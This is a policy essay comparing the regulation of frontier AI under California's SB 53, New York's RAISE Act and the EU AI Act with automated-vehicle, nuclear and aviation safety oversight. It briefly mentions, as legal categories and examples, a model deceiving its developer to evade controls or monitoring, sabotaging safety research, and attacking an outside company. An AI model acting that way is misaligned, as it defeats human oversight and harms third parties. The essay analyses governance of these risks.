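Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

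- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without harming anyone. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would probably not be reportable merely because a model had hacked another company. By contrast, NHTSA's crash order covers a robotaxi collision that causes just over $1,000 of damage. A high threshold spares companies from reporting trivial events, but regulators will also see few of the near misses they could learn from.

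The public will see even less because California exempts the incident reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish annual reports containing only anonymized, combined information. Researchers used individual crash records to study automated vehicles, but they will have no comparable dataset for AI incidents.

### When a company breaks its own framework

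A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

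Fines for inaccurate disclosures under binding AI laws remove one of the main weaknesses of the vehicle self-assessments, which carry no such penalty of their own. But even a single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The company also writes the framework it must obey, and it can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not stop a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It would also do little to enforce a clause as loose as xAI's promise that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, so a company that fears penalties has a reason to write more such clauses.

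The first public accusation under the law depended on loose wording. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this triggered extra protections against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

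OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said in the model's safety report that the extra protections applied only if high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy. If a court accepted that reading, OpenAI would have complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to pick its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

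California has since sued OpenAI over other events. The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company at the end of September. The office announced the lawsuit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive statements about safety.

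California could have sued over a public nuisance or deceptive statements without SB 53, so the case provides little evidence of how well the new law works. The state has apparently not yet won a penalty under SB 53.

### Who checks compliance with SB 53

SB 53 does not require anyone to inspect a company's records to see whether it followed its framework. The emergency office must review incident reports, which come only from companies and members of the public. A company must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it could comply by writing that it uses none.

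The law relies partly on employees instead. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company has broken the law or created a specific catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Employees may notice a broken promise long before an outsider would, but relying on them is a poor substitute for routine inspection because someone has to be willing to come forward.

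### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York has not yet enforced it.

The amended text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, follows SB 53 closely. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of incidents and almost the same finding about voluntary frameworks. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the revenue test replaced a definition based on computing power and reduced the number of developers with the heaviest duties.

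New York's law is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The framework must also describe the company's approach "in detail", a phrase missing from SB 53.

The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider requiring more information. Large developers will pay for it through fees, so it should be less exposed to budget cuts than NHTSA. They must also file a statement with the office before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. Filing it resembles getting a permit, except that the office does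 not have to judge the model's safety first.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's final act omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions. Both are ways to find out whether companies comply. California kept whistleblower protections, but neither state requires an audit.

### What the states took from the Seoul promises

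Much of the Seoul text has a counterpart in the two state laws.

| Seoul promise | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers must publish one and comply with it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the company chooses |
| Explain how to keep risks below the thresholds | The framework must cover safeguards and how the company reviews them before release |
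| Publish the reasons for changes | The company must do so within 30 days of a material change |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | No such duty, unless the company puts one in its framework |
| Explain "how, if at all," outsiders check the company | The company must explain this, but need not let anyone check |

The states made the paperwork mandatory but left out the promise to stop, which was the most demanding. They also left out several of the broader White House commitments repeated at Seoul, such as rewarding people who report flaws and researching societal risks. The laws' provisions on independent verification stay close to the weak Seoul wording.

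Despite the similarities, the companies' own frameworks are a more likely source for California's law than the promises they made at Seoul. State lawmakers introduced a bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the summit, and the first company frameworks also predated it. SB 53 implements later recommendations from a working group that Newsom appointed, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*.

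### The European Union's duties and voluntary code

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act, a month before the White House announced the AI pledges. EU governments gave the act final approval on May 21, 2024, the same day the Seoul commitments came out.

Under the act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them (including by adversarial methods), assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher (DLA Piper, 2025), so the European rules reach more models.

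These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The act sets out the duties in general terms, so in July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. A provider that follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show compliance by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act still applies to both.

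Unlike a vehicle developer that ignores NHTSA's self-assessment, an AI provider that ignores the European code must still describe its approach to safety in some other form, and it may find its own method harder to defend. Voluntary guidance can thus reduce uncertainty about a binding rule without replacing it.

The code also calls for more verification than the American state laws do. It calls for independent outside evaluations of models with systemic risk, although a company can omit them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The commission can also evaluate a model itself. Like CAISI's testing, this would give officials evidence that did not come from the company, but unlike CAISI, the commission does not need the company's agreement.

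### Did the pledges help defeat stronger bills?

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability or set any requirements that companies must meet before training.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed a law by a year. In the passage quoted by Bloomberg Government, he said he shared the bill's goals but objected that it was not based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He did not argue there that voluntary promises were enough, so the veto is weak evidence that the pledges blocked a law.

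OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom, sent while SB 53 was before the legislature, is better evidence for the delay theory. OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, so a voluntary agreement would have substituted for a state duty.

California accepted only a much narrower version of this idea. The emergency office may allow developers to meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. A company that chose this route and then ignored the document would violate SB 53, so the clause could make voluntary federal guidance binding on it.

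Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 and that lawmakers gave up safety and liability provisions. Lobbying could explain the lack of stronger duties even without the pledges. But the frameworks probably made a compromise easier, because lawmakers could require something that the leading companies already did. The frameworks may therefore have helped the law pass while limiting what it contained.

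### Federal attempts to override state laws

The largest threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

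In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to override state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The center said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements. A state can thus weaken a law during a legal challenge even if no judge has found it invalid, though Colorado may have had other reasons for the change.

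None of these steps repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but Congress could override both. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

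The FRONTIER Act would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which include the main subjects of both state laws. It would require more of companies in exchange for overriding state rules than the 2026 SELF DRIVE bill, which would override some state vehicle rules without requiring anyone to review a company's safety case.

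In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law. New York could then probably keep its 72-hour deadline if the federal deadline were longer. But someone would have to decide which law was more protective when, for example, one required audits and the other required faster reports.

None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in January unless it passes first. Democrats, who will control the House in the next Congress, are rewriting the bill to protect stronger state rules.

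| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check on companies |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit required |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit required |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The commission can evaluate models |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed | Would require independent audits |

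### How quickly law followed the voluntary schemes

NHTSA issued its first guidance on automated vehicles in September 2016. It ordered companies to report crashes 57 months later, in June 2021. Ten years after that guidance, no federal standard covers how well an automated vehicle drives. The White House announced the first AI pledges in July 2023, and Newsom signed SB 53 about 26 months later.

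These figures compare a federal order on vehicles with a state law on AI, which makes the move to binding disclosure look much faster for AI. California's rules for testing automated vehicles took effect in 2014, two years before the federal guidance, and required companies to obtain permits and report crashes. If state laws count, binding disclosure for vehicles came before the voluntary federal scheme.

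AI's lead is much smaller when only federal action is compared. Biden's 2023 order led to a reporting duty within months, but Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and Congress has still not passed a replacement more than 40 months after the first pledges. At the same point in the vehicle scheme, January 2020, NHTSA had not yet required crash reports, and two months later it refused to make self-assessments mandatory.

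Federal inaction also helps explain why California moved when it did. In his signing statement, Newsom defended the state's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California's willingness to legislate may therefore explain the short gap between the pledges and SB 53 better than the pledges themselves do.

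SB 53 is better compared with mandatory crash reporting than with the missing driving standard, because it requires companies to disclose and follow their own rules but does not set a level of safety that a model must reach. NHTSA took more than twice as long to order crash reports as California took to require AI frameworks, even though NHTSA already had the power to order them in 2016 and California needed a new statute.

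## Objections to using vehicles as a precedent for AI

Automated vehicles and frontier AI models differ in ways that could make the vehicle record a poor guide to AI policy. A difference matters here if it changes how likely voluntary disclosure is to give the public and regulators the safety information they need.

### Visible crashes and less visible harms

A car crash happens at a known place and time, and researchers can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used a public database of AI incidents to estimate a rate of 1.67 automated-vehicle incidents per million miles. The figure is rough because the incidents came from several jurisdictions but the mileage came only from California.

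A chatbot or coding agent has no obvious unit of use equivalent to a mile driven. Researchers could count queries, but most queries carry almost no risk and a few carry a great deal. Some harms are also too diffuse to notice, such as slightly bad advice to millions of people. Others, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, may be so rare that there is no record from which to estimate a rate.

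Rare harms are hard to measure even for vehicles. In the areas that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied in *Rise of the machines*, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles there without a driver and had no fatal crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have about a one-in-three chance (e^−1.1) of having none. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the risk is low.

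Voluntary disclosure is less adequate for AI than for vehicles. A vehicle developer that exaggerates its safety will probably have crashes that contradict its claims, but an AI developer could exaggerate for years before any event exposed the problem. The people harmed by an AI system also may not be the developer's customers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the example of a model that attacks an outside company without hurting its developer or user, and argues that customer demand is therefore too weak to make developers invest enough in safety.

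### Power to act regardless of disclosure

NHTSA could order a recall whether or not a company had published a self-assessment, but no US body appears to have a comparable power over frontier models. The Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluates models with the companies' agreement and cannot order a company to withdraw one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalize companies that break disclosure rules, but neither lets officials remove a model from use because they consider it unsafe. A court might order OpenAI to change its conduct if California wins its public nuisance suit, but that would require long litigation. NHTSA already has an established procedure and technical staff.

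Withdrawing a model can be easier than recalling a car, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off. But if the company has published the model's weights, nobody can retrieve the copies.

Voluntary disclosure is also less adequate for AI because officials lack the power to order a recall. If they learn of a danger, they may have to rely on the company to respond.

### Fewer developers

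NHTSA counted 59 developers of automated vehicles, while only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments. With so few companies, outsiders can easily name those that have not published a framework, as METR did, and can read every framework closely. This makes voluntary disclosure somewhat more adequate for AI than for vehicles, at least in getting companies to participate.

The contrast is smaller than these counts suggest, because a few companies also dominated automated driving. Teoh and colleagues identified 159 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's vehicles accounted for 89 and Cruise's for 50. Waymo and General Motors, which owned Cruise, were among the first three companies to publish self-assessments. Cruise was also closely watched, yet it left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports.

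A small group of powerful companies may also have more influence over what it promises. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), a policy executive at Mozilla, compared the White House commitments to decades of internet companies ignoring rules they had written for themselves. Griffin also objected that academics and civil society groups had little part in shaping the commitments. That objection is sound, but the article cites no specific broken promise, so it is better as a warning than as evidence.

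### Faster change

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes auditing AI before release as "a moving target" because capabilities change quickly. It adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about aircraft standards.

Vehicle research has a milder version of this problem. Teoh and colleagues published a study in July 2026 that used data on crashes up to December 2024. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about four-fifths of them after the study period ended. It had also started driving on freeways, which the study excluded.

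Rapid change is a good argument for disclosure over fixed technical standards, since a company can revise a report faster than a government can revise a standard. But it doesn't justify keeping disclosure voluntary, because mandatory disclosure can also be flexible. SB 53 requires a safety framework and still lets the company change it. Voluntary reports with no duty to update work less well for AI than for vehicles because AI reports go out of date sooner. AI companies have revised their frameworks more often than vehicle developers revised their self-assessments, but some of the AI companies' revisions weakened earlier promises.

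### The cost of delay

In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published by the R Street Institute in April 2026, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that Congress made a deadly mistake when it failed to pass the 2017 vehicle bills. More than 278,000 people died in US traffic from 2018 to 2024, and they believe wider use of automated vehicles would have saved many of them. In their view, safety advocates were too willing to treat existing auto safety rules as good enough, although such rules can do only so much about human error. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch AI models, so that speculative fears do not delay AI's benefits too.

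In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the state highway safety officials' association complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

Recent studies support the claim that one company's driverless cars crash much less often than people do.

| Study | Producer | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
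|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS, funded by insurers | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Insurance claims study | Published by Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo's safety page | Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries |

The insurance figures come from the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the claims study compared Waymo only with newer human-driven cars, many of which have modern driver assistance.

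The IIHS study is the most independent of the three, though it also relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS researchers read the crash narratives and judged which events an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The judgments were subjective, but the gap is too wide for a few mistakes to explain. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why injuries were rarer.

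Frazier and Thierer are therefore right that delay can lead to deaths, but the evidence that the bills' failure caused many deaths is much weaker. Waymo only opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and its 50 million miles through 2024 were about 0.02% of the miles people drove in the same areas. Human drivers would have had about one fatal crash over that distance. To prevent a noticeable share of 278,000 deaths, the bills would have had to make driverless fleets thousands of times larger within a few years. Companies could already deploy automated cars with ordinary controls without a new federal law, so cost and unfinished technology probably held them back more than Congress did.

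Not all the fears were speculative, either. The article does not mention that an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg while the Senate bill was still pending.

The argument applies to some uses of AI better than others. If a model takes over a task that people already do, such as reading medical scans, researchers can compare its error rate with the human error rate. No such baseline exists for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. The argument is also stronger against bans and slow approvals than against disclosure, because a company can publish a safety report without keeping its product off the market.

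### Whether Waymo's record vindicates self-assessment

Publishing a self-assessment evidently did not make a company safe. Waymo was the first company to publish one and now has the best-documented safety record, but Uber and General Motors published them too, and their automated driving programs ended after serious crashes or the loss of public trust that followed.

The self-assessments also contributed nothing to the crash-rate calculations, which combined mandatory crash reports with mileage that Waymo chose to publish. The mileage is a success for voluntary disclosure, because it is precise and outsiders can combine it with the mandatory reports. Yet a company with a poor crash rate has the least reason to volunteer its mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough that someone might have called the police, about twice the share for other companies,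 but they could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage.

A good average can also hide specific failures. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo's cars had driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and obstructed emergency vehicles. IIHS considers the current data too poor to monitor a large expansion, and its researchers want companies to be required to report mileage by month and location.

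### Peer inspections of nuclear plants

Voluntary schemes can verify what companies do, although the vehicle record might suggest otherwise. The American nuclear industry is the best example. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a presidential commission recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". Utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants.

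NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote with INPO, describes how the inspections work. A plant hosts a major visit about every two years. Full peer reviews, which follow the program of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, usually bring 18 to 25 experts. Between them, INPO sends a team whose size depends on how well the plant is performing. The inspectors:

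- examine areas such as maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection
- watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies
- compare the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules
- report the results to the utility's chief executive, including, for INPO's own visits, a score from 1 to 5

INPO then checks whether the utility has fixed the problems and monitors performance data between visits. If a utility does not respond, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. The work is expensive. INPO has an operating budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, about 70 of them on loan. It expected utilities to lend another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

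INPO writes that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and safety systems more reliable. But it was describing its own results, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from peer review. Still, INPO's inspectors enter the plant, watch people work and return to check for changes, none of which NHTSA does with a self-assessment.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, keeps its plant reports confidential. In *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, INPO officials argued that publicity would make utilities defensive and less candid. That is plausible, but the secrecy also meant less public information about safety problems. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission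 (NRC) skipped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

### The pressures behind the inspections

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's voluntary safety body, has no legal authority over utilities, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, inspects them and can fine their owners. If INPO finds that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC is told. In 1991, the General Accounting Office found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC had cut one type of special inspection in 1982, from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar work, so even a good voluntary scheme can displace some public oversight.

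Insurance adds a financial incentive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by utilities, covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. It receives INPO's evaluation reports and checks them for problems that could affect whether it will insure a plant.

Nuclear utilities also share a reputation. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, an older federal account, attributes their support for INPO to their recognition that one utility's actions affect them all. INPO had 27 members at the time, so each could plausibly know how the others were doing.

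Frontier AI companies face weaker versions of the pressures that support peer review among nuclear utilities. No federal licensing agency could step in if peer review of AI companies failed. Insurance for AI is still new, and Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, notes that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. A serious AI accident could damage every developer's reputation, but a rival might also gain customers. Waymo, for example, kept expanding after Cruise stopped operating. Most nuclear utilities historically served separate regions, but AI companies compete directly and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

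Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argue that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum can use companies' expertise to reduce AI risks. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators. The nuclear case supports the idea that an industry group can verify safety work if it has inspectors, access and a regulator behind it, none of which come from publishing a framework.

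### Voluntary incident reporting in aviation

Aviation's confidential reporting system shows another way binding rules can support a voluntary scheme. Since the 1970s, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver encourages reporting because the regulator could otherwise impose a penalty.

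*Beyond Training* (2026) considers aviation most useful to AI as a model for incident reporting, and notes that the industry invests heavily in learning from each failure. A similar system for AI could collect the near misses that SB 53's high reporting threshold leaves out. But an engineer who reports a dangerous test result may fear an employer more than a regulator, so lawmakers would probably have to protect engineers from retaliation as well as from fines.
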